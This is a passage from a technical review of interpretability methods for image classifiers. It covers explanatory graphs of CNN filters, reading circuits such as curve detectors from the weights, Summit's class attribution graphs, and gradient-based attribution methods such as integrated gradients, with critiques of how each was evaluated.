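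A node that always lands on the beak keeps a nearly constant distance from the head, so it should have low instability. For a raw filter, the distance is measured from the position of its highest response.

| Network | Raw filters | Part patterns | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

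On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the VGG-16 figures correspond to a typical variation of about 44 pixels for filters and 20 for part patterns. The part patterns were also steadier than the mid-level features found by two older methods, which scored 0.1341 and 0.2291.

### How much the Gaussians contribute to stability

The location instability results look strong, but the test's design favours the graph in ways that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. The main problem is that the graph's location rule selects positions partly for their stability. It multiplies a unit's response by the pattern's probability at that position, which favours units near the predicted place whatever the filter detects.

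If a filter responded at random across an image of width 1, its highest peak would be equally likely to be anywhere, and the peak's position would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. A node whose Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.05 would select a unit near its predicted position, with a spread of roughly 0.05 or less. The node would therefore look several times more stable than the filter, even though neither had detected an object part.

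In the graph's top layer, the predicted position is a fixed point in an image that Zhang and colleagues have already cropped to the bird. The crop removes much of the variation in the bird's position, and only the graph makes use of this. They do not report results for a graph fitted to an untrained network, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the Gaussians alone. They also do not report results for a detector that always chooses the same point in the crop, which would be another useful control.

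Their selection of nodes adds to the problem. They compared the 500 highest-scoring nodes with the 500 filters that responded most strongly, using only the top 20 images for each. Those 500 are the top 0.8 per cent of the VGG-16 graph's 61,440 nodes, but the top 12 per cent of the network's 4,224 convolutional filters. The node scores also include the positional probability, while the filters were ranked by response strength. Since some filters have 40 nodes each, the 500 nodes could come from as few as 13 filters.

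It is also unclear how far the result generalises, because all four networks had specialised in birds. In an ordinary VGG-16 with 1,000 classes, the same filter may respond to birds, cars and furniture, and its activation may be much harder to divide into parts.

Still, the landmarks are independent evidence, because people placed them and the fitting doesn't use them. If the patterns followed background clutter, their distances from the head and tail would vary, so the chosen positions probably move with the bird. It is less clear that the filter detects a body part there, since any place at a steady distance from the landmarks scores well, including a spot on the branch under the bird's feet.

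### Finding heads from three labelled examples

The third experiment tests whether the patterns are useful for finding a named part. The explanatory graph has no names for its nodes, so Zhang and colleagues built a second graph on top of it, called an And-Or graph. An OR node in this graph chooses its best-scoring child, and an AND node combines all its children. The graph has four levels:

| Level | Type | Role |
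|---|---|---|
| Semantic part, such as the head | OR | Chooses the best-scoring template |
| Part template, such as the head in one pose | AND | Combines the scores and positions of many part patterns |
| Part pattern from the explanatory graph | OR | Chooses the best-scoring unit in its filter's feature map |
| Unit | Terminal | Supplies the response multiplied by the pattern's probability |

For each category, they used three images with a labelled head, one for each of three templates. To build a template, the algorithm looks for part patterns that score highly in the labelled image and lie near the head. It measures nearness with a wide Gaussian, whose standard deviation is 0.3 times the image width. The algorithm keeps 10 per cent of all the nodes for CUB200-2011 and ILSVRC Animal-Part (6,144 patterns in the VGG-16 graph) and 40 per cent for VOC Part (24,576 patterns).

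The template also stores $\delta_V$, the displacement from each pattern $V$ to the head. In a new image, every pattern votes for a head position by adding this displacement to its own position $p_V$. The template adds up the scores of its $K$ patterns and averages their votes:

$$S_{\text{template}}=\sum_{V} S_V, \qquad p_{\text{template}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{V}\left(p_V+\delta_V\right)$$

If three patterns predicted horizontal positions of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.34, the template would place the head at 0.31. The highest-scoring of the three templates determines the semantic part's position.

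Zhang and colleagues compared the result with a range of other methods, all with the same three labelled heads. They measured a normalised distance between the predicted and true positions, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Explanatory graph | Best baseline in the main comparison | Earlier And-Or graph with supervised patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 | 0.0862 | 0.2333 | 0.0915 |
| VOC Part, average | 0.1765 | 0.244 | 0.1767 |
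| ILSVRC Animal-Part, average | 0.1250 | 0.184 | 0.1344 |

The explanatory graph cut the error on CUB200-2011 by 63 per cent compared with the best baseline in the main comparison, a method that selects individual filters as part detectors. On the other two datasets, the best baseline was a linear classifier on VGG-16 features, and the reductions were 28 and 32 per cent. Despite these average reductions, at least one of these baselines did better on 7 of the 37 categories, including cows, zebras and elephants.

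A separate comparison is with a closer competitor, the same group's earlier And-Or graph, which uses part annotations to find its patterns. The explanatory graph's error was lower by 6 per cent on CUB200-2011, 7 per cent on ILSVRC Animal-Part and 0.1 per cent on VOC Part. Most of its advantage over the other baselines therefore seems to come from having many patterns vote in an And-Or graph. The explanatory graph itself contributes patterns that match the supervised ones but are found without part labels, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than the figure of 63 per cent suggests.

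Under a different measure, a prediction counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. The explanatory graph was correct on 20.3 per cent of VOC Part images and 39.1 per cent of ILSVRC Animal-Part images, averaged over categories. Fast R-CNN, an object detector, came second with 15.5 and 31.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that this measure puts their method at a disadvantage, because the method estimates only a part's centre and doesn't properly model its size.

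The localisation result avoids the circularity in the instability measure, because a stable pattern improves the result only if it helps to find a head that a person has labelled. It also avoids the selection of 500 favourable nodes. Position in the crop could still help, but the comparison includes a partial check on this. When Zhang and colleagues gave the linear classifier each patch's position as an extra input, its error on CUB200-2011 stayed at 0.3120. They don't report the error from guessing the average position of the three labelled heads.

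Even so, the result is stronger evidence for the patterns as a group than for any one of them. An average of 6,144 votes can be accurate even when the individual votes are poor, if their errors partly cancel. Each network again handled only one category. A feature map can also contain good information about the head's position that the classifier doesn't use.

### Do filters encode object parts?

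The explanatory graph is built on the assumption that filters in high layers mainly encode object parts. Network Dissection, which does not rely on this assumption, measures how well a filter's strongest activations overlap with image regions that people have labelled as parts, objects, scenes, materials, textures or colours. Zhang and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for using only the strongest activations.

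Zhang and colleagues nevertheless rely on it for their choice of high layers, where it found larger parts. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later paper from the same group, adds that filters in low layers usually represent textures. The VGG-16 graph starts at the ninth of thirteen convolutional layers, which avoids the simplest textures, but not every filter at that depth detects a part.

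Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, directly tested whether filters correspond to object parts, mainly using an AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection. They treated every peak in a filter's feature map as a possible detection of a part, then compared these detections with labelled boxes. To improve the matches, they trained a regression for every pairing of a filter and a part, which shifted and resized the detection to fit the part better. They also searched for combinations of filters that detected a part better than any single filter.

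Only 34 of the 105 labelled parts passed the test. These were mostly large or distinctive parts, such as torsos, heads and wheels. Parts emerged more clearly in deeper layers, especially in VGG-16, and less clearly in networks trained to classify scenes. So the explanatory graph uses a network and layers in which parts emerge relatively clearly, and its localisation test uses heads, one of the easier parts.

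Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also showed people the ten images of each object class that activated a filter most strongly, and asked whether the highlighted regions had something in common. On average, 7 per cent of filters matched a part of the object. About another 10 per cent matched something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or an assembly of several parts. Most filters didn't respond consistently to anything people could name.

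These figures are compatible with the explanatory graph. A filter that responds to a horse's head in one image and its neck in another would look inconsistent to the raters, and the graph is meant to split such filters. But the figures give little support for assigning every filter 20 or 40 part patterns, as the VGG-16 graph does, because some filters may have no parts to separate.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also found that recognising each object class depended mostly on about nine filters, and that people matched 40 per cent of these to a part. Researchers who inspect the most useful filters can therefore overestimate how common part detectors are in the layer as a whole. The finding partly supports Zhang and colleagues, since it suggests that parts matter more to classification than the figure of 7 per cent implies.

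Backgrounds and colours matter as well. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) built a graph of concept vectors for VGG-16's "tow truck" class. In the early layers, they found oriented patterns and the colour brown. In later layers, concepts for wheels and asphalt fed into one for a wheel on the road. In the last convolutional layer, the trucks strongly influenced the class score, but so did a concept covering roads, trees, people and the cars being towed.

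*LLEXICORP* (2025), a system that labels the concepts in a convolutional network, has a separate category for this kind of context. In its example of an American chameleon, the eye is part of the animal, while leaves and stems are part of its usual surroundings. An explanatory graph doesn't make this distinction, so it can't show that the network has relied on the background.

Zhang and Zhu describe a network that had learned to detect lipstick in photographs of faces by using features around the eyes. Masking the mouth or pasting in another one hardly changed the network's score. An explanatory graph for this network could contain stable patterns for both the eyes and the mouth without showing which of them affected the lipstick score.

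### Kowal and colleagues' objections

Kowal and colleagues argue that explanatory graphs cover only object parts, do not account for superposition, lack meaningful edge weights and work only for convolutional networks.

Zhang and colleagues are largely right that the graph's patterns match object parts. The equations would also allow a pattern to be a texture in a steady position, but a texture that can appear anywhere, such as fur or spots, has no single position to learn. Zhang and colleagues concede that separating textural patterns from filters is still difficult, and they call the graph a rough representation of the network.

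Whether the objection about superposition holds depends on how the term is defined. Kowal and colleagues explain it as more than one concept per filter, which the explanatory graph can handle, at least when the concepts occur in different places. Under the narrower definition, superposition also means that one feature is spread over several filters. The graph does not capture this, because every node belongs to exactly one filter, and an edge can link patterns from different filters but never merges them into a single feature.

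This is a serious limitation, given Fong and Vedaldi's finding that most kinds of concept are easier to detect from many filters together. The And-Or graph does combine patterns from many filters into one head, but only after someone has labelled a head. The combination therefore reflects what that person wanted to find and doesn't recover a feature that the network had spread across filters.

The graph's edges have no weights. The variance that the model estimates for each parent could serve as a weight, but it would measure how well the parent predicts a position, and a good predictor may have no effect on the class score. None of the three experiments tests the edges separately from the nodes.

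Explanatory graphs are restricted to convolutional networks because they need feature maps. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, also retain position information, so someone could try to adapt the mixture model to them. But each patch exchanges information with all the others, so a response at one position may not describe what is there.

### Interpretable filters, decision trees and newer part graphs

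Instead of splitting mixed filters after training, the same group also tried to train filters that would not need splitting. Their interpretable convolutional network adds a loss for each filter to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{Loss}=\text{Loss}(\hat{y},y^*)+\sum_f \text{Loss}_f, \qquad \text{Loss}_f=-\mathrm{MI}(X_f;T)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $y^*$ is the correct label, $X_f$ is the filter's feature map and $T$ is a set of templates. Each template is the ideal feature map for a part at one position, with a single peak there. $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature map reduces uncertainty about which template applies. The loss trains a filter to respond to only one category, and to produce one peak when an object of that category is present. Like the explanatory graph, this method needs no part labels.

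Zhang and Zhu explain that this also rests on the assumption that a filter with many peaks in an image is more likely to describe a colour, edge or texture than a part. They suggest that a part that occurs twice, such as an eye, can still fit this assumption, because the surroundings of the left and right eyes are mirror images, so each can have its own filter.

Interpretable filters are easier to read than ordinary ones, but they don't show whether ordinary filters encode parts, because the loss trains the interpretable ones to do so. Explaining the modified network also doesn't explain the original. Zhang reports that the modified networks outperformed ordinary ones at classifying several categories, but he also describes a general conflict between interpretability and performance.

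To get around this conflict, the group left the original network unchanged and trained a second one, the explainer, to reconstruct its feature maps. The explainer has one track for object parts and another for everything else, and mixes them as

$$x=p\,x_{\text{interpretable}}+(1-p)\,x_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Training pushes $p$ upwards so that the part track does as much of the reconstruction as it can. This helps measure how much of a feature map parts can account for, which the explanatory graph does not measure. Zhang illustrates the aim with a hypothetical network in which parts explain 83 per cent of the information, textures explain 7 per cent and the remaining 10 per cent has no interpretation.

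The group's decision trees cover the fully connected layers, which follow the convolutions and are omitted from the explanatory graph. For a given image, the tree estimates which filters in the top convolutional layer the network used for its prediction, and how much each contributed. Zhang and Zhu describe a tree that groups the network's decisions under general rules, which branch into more specific ones. Unlike an edge in the explanatory graph, a contribution in the tree concerns the network's output. But the tree relies on interpretable filters to give those contributions a meaning, so it can't simply be attached to the explanatory graph of an ordinary VGG-16.

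By 2025, this work was more a part of the field's history than a tool in regular use. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses the group's And-Or part graphs as an example of graph-based explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) treats interpretable filters as a line of research and notes that ordinary filters often learn entangled patterns. The group's starting problem, that a single filter doesn't typically correspond to a single concept, is now common background. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), for instance, mentions it in an introduction for physicists. No replication of the explanatory graph's results seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

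Part graphs have continued in another form. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined vision transformers that explain a classification by identifying parts of the image. They replaced a part's pixels with the mean colour and measured how much evidence the model still attributed to that part. Existing models retained 75 to 95 per cent of it, because the evidence had come from elsewhere in the image. Making the models process each part in isolation reduced accuracy on CUB200-2011 by 33 to 82 percentage points.

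They then built a classifier that avoids the problem by design. It divides an object into six parts, processes each one separately, and adds an edge for each of the 15 pairs. Each edge depends only on the pixels of its two parts, and the class score is an exact sum of the node and edge terms. Each edge therefore has a clear numerical meaning, which the explanatory graph's edges lack. But the new edges link parts of an image rather than layers of a network, and they belong to a new classifier rather than explaining an existing one.

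Tomczyk and colleagues didn't test convolutional networks, where information spreads more slowly across the image. But in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a unit's theoretical receptive field is larger than the whole image, so a unit over a bird's head can respond partly to its wings or to the sky. It would be easy to apply their masking test to an explanatory graph by covering the head and checking whether the head patterns' scores fall.

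## Reading connections from the weights and summarising them over a class

An explanatory graph takes its edges from where filters respond and ignores the weights that connect them. These weights are the connections between neighbouring layers, and they can be read from any trained network without running it on images. But few researchers had looked at them beyond the first layer, where each weight applies directly to a colour in the image. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare interpreting the weights to reading a compiled program, where every instruction is visible but nothing is named.

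### A connection as a small picture

Olah and colleagues treat the grid of weights between two filters as a picture. A positive weight in the top row means that the earlier filter excites the later one when it responds in the top part of the later filter's window, and a negative weight there means that the response inhibits the later filter.

The picture is useful only to someone who knows what both filters respond to. Voss's group therefore labels each filter with a feature visualisation, a synthetic image that an algorithm adjusts until the filter responds as strongly as possible. In their comparison with a compiled program, these images serve as variable names.

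The car detector in InceptionV1's layer mixed4c is a good example. Its weights from window filters are positive at the top of the grid, and those from wheel filters are positive at the bottom. A simplified version with made-up weights, the same across each row, might look like this:

| Position in the 3 × 3 grid | Weight from the window filter | Weight from the wheel filter |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | +1 | −1 |
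| Middle row | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row | −1 | +1 |

If a car produces a window response of 2 at the top and a wheel response of 3 at the bottom, the sum is 2 + 3 = 5. Turning the car upside down gives −5, which the ReLU changes to 0. The negative weights also help prevent false detections. A house with windows on two floors might produce a window response of 2 in both the top and bottom rows, and these cancel out. Without the negative weights, the house would score 2 and be weakly detected as a car.

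The nine weights in each of these grids add up to zero, so reducing each edge to the sum of its weights would make both windows and wheels appear irrelevant to the car detector.

Voss's group also divides the weights by position. For each position in the grid, they make one synthetic image that represents the weights from all the lower filters together. For the real car detector, this gives a grid of images with windows above wheels, which provides a quick overview of the whole filter. This method works less well for a polysemantic filter, because one position may have to represent several unrelated things.

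Olah's group followed a longer circuit, which recognises dogs' heads, through four layers of InceptionV1. One chain of filters responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image chain to heads facing right. The two chains inhibit each other at each step, and a filter at the end responds to heads facing either way. Some of the filters in between respond to a head with a neck, and their weights are excitatory only where the head is on the correct side. The signs and positions of the weights are good evidence that the network doesn't just recognise dogs from eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement, although Olah and colleagues note that more direct connections to the head detectors also exist. A list of the most relevant filters wouldn't have ruled out that possibility.

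### Expanded weights for layers that aren't adjacent

Many of the grids that Olah's group shows are calculated rather than stored in the network. Much of InceptionV1 passes through bottlenecks, which are 1 × 1 convolutions that reduce a layer to far fewer filters before a larger convolution. The bottleneck filters are often polysemantic because so much information passes through them, so Olah's group skips them and calculates the weights from the wider layer below.

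Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. Without a ReLU in between, two convolutions in a row are equivalent to one larger convolution, whose weights are

$$E_{k,i}(s) = \sum_j \sum_{q+r=s} K_{k,j}(q)\,K_{j,i}(r)$$

Here $K_{j,i}(r)$ is the weight from lower filter $i$ to middle filter $j$ at relative position $r$, and $K_{k,j}(q)$ is the weight from $j$ to upper filter $k$ at relative position $q$. Each product of these weights gives the strength of one route from $i$ to $k$, and the strengths of routes with the same total displacement $s$ add up. Two 3 × 3 convolutions therefore give a 5 × 5 grid. Voss's group obtains the grid by taking gradients through the network after removing each non-linear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. Unlike an ordinary gradient-based score, the result does not depend on the image.

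Expanding the weights sometimes reveals a simpler pattern. Filter 208 in layer mixed3b gets its strongest inputs from five filters in the layer below. Each of the five distinguishes black and white from colour in some arrangement, but their combined effect isn't obvious. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that filter 208 responds to an absence of colour in the middle of its field.

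But ignoring the ReLU can also make a real connection disappear. InceptionV1 has filters that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth area on the other. This pattern is a useful sign of an object in front of a blurred background. A boundary detector in mixed3b, filter 345, combines such filters facing in opposite directions.

Suppose one filter has a weight of +1 for detail on the left and −1 for detail on the right, a second filter has the reverse, and the boundary detector adds their outputs. The expanded weight for detail on the left is 1 − 1 = 0, and on the right it is also 0, so the boundary detector seems not to respond to detail. With the ReLU in place, if an image has detail of strength 1 on the left and none on the right, the first filter outputs 1. The second filter's sum is −1, which the ReLU changes to 0, so the boundary detector receives 1.

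Voss's group found this cancellation in the real network. A filter two layers below the boundary detector strongly influenced the filters in between but had almost no expanded weight to the detector. They suggest looking at the gradient for a particular image instead, or finding the largest gradient that any image could produce.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The most thorough test of weight reading examines ten filters in mixed3b that respond to curves in different orientations. Reading the weights correctly depends on labelling the filters accurately, so Cammarata's group devoted an article, *Curve Detectors* (2020), to what these filters respond to before explaining how they work.

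For one of the ten, filter 379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the filter had responded. The strongest responses were reliably to curves in the right orientation, while weaker responses were far more common and more mixed. When the group weighted each image by the size of its response, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the filter's activity. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, and some of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Drawings of curves, which avoid the labelling problem, produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

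The main inputs to these filters are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer below. Olah's group found that the 5 × 5 grid for a simple curve filter with the same orientation has positive weights along a curve, surrounded by zero or slightly negative ones. The upper filter therefore responds when short pieces of curve lie end to end along a longer one. Simple curves in the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. The grids are much the same for each upper filter, rotated to match its orientation.

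Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced these connections back to the input in *Curve Circuits*. They sorted the filters of the first five layers into families and worked out how each family builds the next, as Rabiza (2024) explains in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, rough lines into lines and early curves, and these into the final curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the rotational symmetry reduces what needs explaining by a factor of around 50.

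They then tested this account by building the circuit from scratch. Olah set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the algorithm they had worked out, without copying values from InceptionV1. When the group showed both networks the same drawn curves, the artificial filters' responses approximated those of InceptionV1's filters across a range of radii and orientations.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would probably have produced filters that didn't work. Rabiza concludes that the account accurately reflects how the curve circuit is organised. That goes a little beyond what the test shows, since two networks can respond alike to drawn curves but compute their responses differently. The artificial filters were also less robust to colour and texture, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand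 the role of many smaller weights. Some of those weights may make the natural filters work on photographs.

Olah's group found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, though they describe their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since reported a similar circuit in a vision transformer, which has no convolutional hierarchy of this kind. Colour-contrast features in the transformer's first layer combine into a line detector, line features combine into a curve detector, and line and curve features combine into a more complex curve detector.

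The original circuit is also incomplete, because its ten filters leave gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, filled some of these gaps using sparse autoencoders, which can find features spread over several filters. A graph with one node per filter had therefore missed some of the curve detectors, even in this closely studied part of the network.

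### When a large weight doesn't matter

A weight affects the output only when the filter below it is active. Filter 379 responds in 11 per cent of cases, so in the rest its weights to the next layer contribute nothing, however large they are. A diagram of the weights shows what the filter would do if it responded, but not how often it responds or whether two strongly connected filters ever interact on real images.

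*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measured how serious this problem can be. It broke a small, one-layer language model into interpretable features and calculated the weights between them by multiplying matrices, much as in expanded weights. It then estimated how much each weight changed the model's output, and whether removing it made the predictions better or worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For example, the largest weight from the word fragment "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

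Large weights weren't always misleading, though. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights raised the scores of Chinese characters and improved the predictions. Misleading weights arise because many connections pass through far fewer dimensions, which leaves accidental connections between unrelated features. InceptionV1's bottlenecks also force many connections through few filters, so its expanded weights could contain similar accidents, but this is a guess until someone makes the same measurements on a convolutional network.

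Reading the weights is safest in the last step of a classifier, where no ReLU comes between the filters' outputs and the class scores. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) studied ResNet-18, which averages each final filter's output over the image and connects the averages to the class scores through a single layer of weights. Two of the three largest weights to the "carton" score came from a filter for boxes and a filter for Chinese text. The text filter makes sense because some networks trained on ImageNet are known to depend on Chinese watermarks. For one photograph of a carton, heat maps for the two filters highlighted the box and the watermark separately.

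Their example also shows that a wrong label can make a graph misleading. Bykov's group chooses a filter's label automatically from a list of concepts, and the original list had no entry for watermarks. The method therefore labelled the text filter "African chameleon", and a graph with that label would have suggested that the carton class depends on lizards. When they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text". The filter ranked an image with Chinese text above one without it 99 per cent of the time.

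The other main obstacle is labour. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, estimate that InceptionV1 has around 10,000 filters, and their group wrote two long articles about ten of them. Every filter also has a long tail of small weights. Voss and colleagues usually leave these weights out because there are too many to inspect, and they don't know how much of the explanation is lost as a result.

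Later layers are harder still. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of early circuit work there to polysemantic filters, and uses sparse autoencoder features as nodes instead. Another option is to shrink the network. According to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, researchers compressed a 60-million-parameter model of part of the monkey visual cortex by a factor of 5,000. That leaves about 12,000 parameters, fewer than in the curve circuit alone. But explaining the compressed network doesn't necessarily explain the original.

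### Summit: counting influences over a class

Hohman and colleagues automated the selection of filters and connections in Summit, an interactive tool that draws an "attribution graph" for each of InceptionV1's 1,000 classes. Summit multiplies the network's weights by the filters' responses to real images, so a filter that doesn't respond has no influence.

To choose nodes, Summit first finds the filters that respond strongly to a class. For each image, it takes the largest value in every filter's feature map and divides it by the sum of these values across the layer. It then records filters from the strongest downwards until they account for about 3 per cent of the total. It would record 15 filters if all 512 in a layer responded equally, but perhaps only one or two if one filter dominated. Finally, it counts how many of the class's images each filter was recorded for.

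The edges come from a second count. The influence of lower filter $i$ on upper filter $j$ is the maximum of their contribution grid:

$$L_{ij} = \max_p \,(X_i * K_{j,i})(p)$$

For each image in a class, Summit finds the five lower filters with the greatest influence on each upper filter and adds one to the count of the edge from each. ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class, so an edge's count can reach about 1,200.

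Neither count is enough to select a readable graph. A strongly active filter may have little connection to the others, and a heavy edge may lead to a filter that hardly responds to the class. Hohman's group combines the two with personalised PageRank, a version of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The personalised version also gives some pages a head start. In standard form, the score of node $v$ is

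$$r_v = (1-\alpha)\,s_v + \alpha \sum_u r_u\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_{v'} w_{uv'}}$$

The head start $s_v$ comes from the filter's activation count, which Summit first divides by the largest count in the same layer. The edge weight $w_{uv}$ is the influence count, and the fraction divides each node's score among its neighbours in proportion to these influence counts. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much a node's score depends on its neighbours rather than on its own activity.

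Summit repeats the PageRank calculation 100 times, then keeps the highest-scoring filters in each layer until they account for 7.5 per cent of that layer's total score. PageRank takes about 30 seconds per class, and Hohman's group produced all 1,000 graphs in under a day on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

The finished graph has a row for each of the nine modules, with the earliest at the bottom. Each node is shown as its filter's feature visualisation, and a node's size shows how many of the class's images had that filter among the strongest. Thicker edges have higher influence counts. Hovering over a node brings up ten image patches that strongly activate the filter, which helps when the feature visualisation is hard to interpret.

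Hohman's group found five filters that appeared to be important for many unrelated classes, including one that responds to the frame of the image. They excluded all five from the graphs and ran everything again. This makes the graphs easier to read, but it also removes filters that the network may use.

### Lionfish, tench and the missing class score

After finding a filter for hands holding fish in the tench graph, Hohman's group looked at the lionfish, a fish that people don't normally pick up because of its venomous spines. The lionfish graph contains no filters for people and few for parts of fish. Most of its filters respond to textures such as stripes and quills, and these filters feed into a late filter for orange fish in water. The tench graph has filters for fingers, hands and people from the early layers onwards, and its first fish filters appear only in mixed4d. When the group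 checked the training photographs, they found that most of the tench were being held by people.

The comparison supports the idea that the graphs reflect differences between classes. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 relies on people to recognise tench, which is how Hohman's group interprets the result. Summit chooses nodes by how strongly they respond and how they influence one another, not by their effect on the class score. A filter for people would respond strongly to photographs of anglers even if it had no effect on the "tench" score. The weights between the last layer and the class scores, which Bykov's group used for cartons, could be used to check this, but a better test would be to disable the filters for people and measure the change in the "tench" score.

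Using activations doesn't solve the problem of the ReLU either. Summit calculates influence before the ReLU and records five influences for every upper filter, even if that filter's output is zero. PageRank should give many of these inactive filters a low score, but the edge counts don't show whether an influence reached the next layer.

Summit captures almost no inhibition, because it keeps only the maximum of each contribution grid. A lower filter that contributes −6 at one position and +1 at another has an influence of 1. A filter that only inhibits has an influence of at most zero, so it would seldom be among the five that Summit counts.

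Counting over a class loses further information. The fifth-largest influence adds as much to a count as the largest, even if it is a hundred times smaller. Filters that matter only in unusual images also tend to get low counts. If 60 of the 1,200 tench photographs showed a fish swimming, a water filter that mattered only in those would have a count of 60, while a filter that responds to hands might have a count of 1,100. The graph could leave out the water filter, even though that filter might best explain how the network classifies a tench in a river.

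A chain of edges can be misleading too. To get past the smaller convolutions inside each Inception module, Summit gives a two-step path the weight of its weaker edge, so a path whose edges have counts of 800 and 300 gets 300. But these counts add up to less than 1,200, so they could come from entirely different photographs, with no image in which both influences were among the top five.

Hohman and colleagues point out that Summit can also run on a single image, which would avoid the problems of averaging. They also suggest replacing the activation counts with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network. Summit would then choose filters by how much they contribute to the class score, so a person in the photograph would no longer be enough to put a "people" filter in the tench graph.

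## Gradient attribution between units and along whole paths

Summit measures a filter's influence on the next layer before the ReLU, so it can count influence that the ReLU then blocks. Gradients avoid this problem because the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero. They can also measure the effect of an early filter on a much later one, or on the class score.

### Activation times gradient

The simplest gradient score for an edge is the lower unit's activation times the derivative of the upper unit with respect to that activation. Hesse and colleagues used this score for filter 1660, and some methods for finding circuits use it to choose their edges. It takes little compute, because one forward pass gives the activations and one backward pass gives the gradients for every lower unit.

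The gradient-times-activation score is exact when the upper unit is a weighted sum of the lower ones, as in a convolution before its ReLU. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the lower activations doubles the upper response, so the scores add up to that response however many layers lie in between.

But most networks have biases, which can make the gradient at a single point misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In a graph, this saturation can remove an edge from a lower unit that supplies more than enough evidence.

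Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that the score can also be too high. If an upper unit computes $\text{ReLU}(h - 1)$ and $h$ is 1.1, the response is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan's group deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of images. The series starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and gradually fades in the real image $x$. The attribution for pixel $i$ is

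$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the class score and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the series and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives 1. That is the full change in the output.

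The attributions of all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This holds because adding up a function's gradient times each small step along a path gives the function's total change. A computer can use only a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the total attribution, which completeness fixes, depends only on the two endpoints, while each feature's share depends on the path between them. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path by arguing that no other single path always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

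Another option is to average over several routes, which can give a different answer. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is smaller along the whole path. If we change one input at a time and average over the two orders, each input gets half the credit. Both answers satisfy completeness, and neither is obviously wrong.

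### Internal influence and conductance

Integrated gradients scores pixels, and two groups extended the idea to hidden units in 2018. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed internal influence. They divide the network into a lower part $h$, which turns an image into activations $z = h(x)$, and an upper part $g$, which turns these into a quantity of interest. The influence of unit $j$ is its average gradient:

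$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z = h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The quantity of interest can be a class score or the difference between two scores. The distribution $P$ can cover a single image, every image of a class, or the faded images used in integrated gradients. The same formula therefore works for both a single-image graph and a class graph.

Leino and colleagues tested this on VGG-16. The middle-layer filter that most favoured "sports car" over "convertible" usually responded to the top of the car. They also kept only the most influential units in the first fully connected layer and set the rest to zero. The reduced network recognised 71 per cent of chainsaws, compared with 14 per cent for the full network and 21 per cent when they chose the units by activation. They tried keeping many different numbers of units and reported the best result, which favours the reduced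 network over the full one. The comparison with activation is fairer because both ways of choosing units had this advantage.

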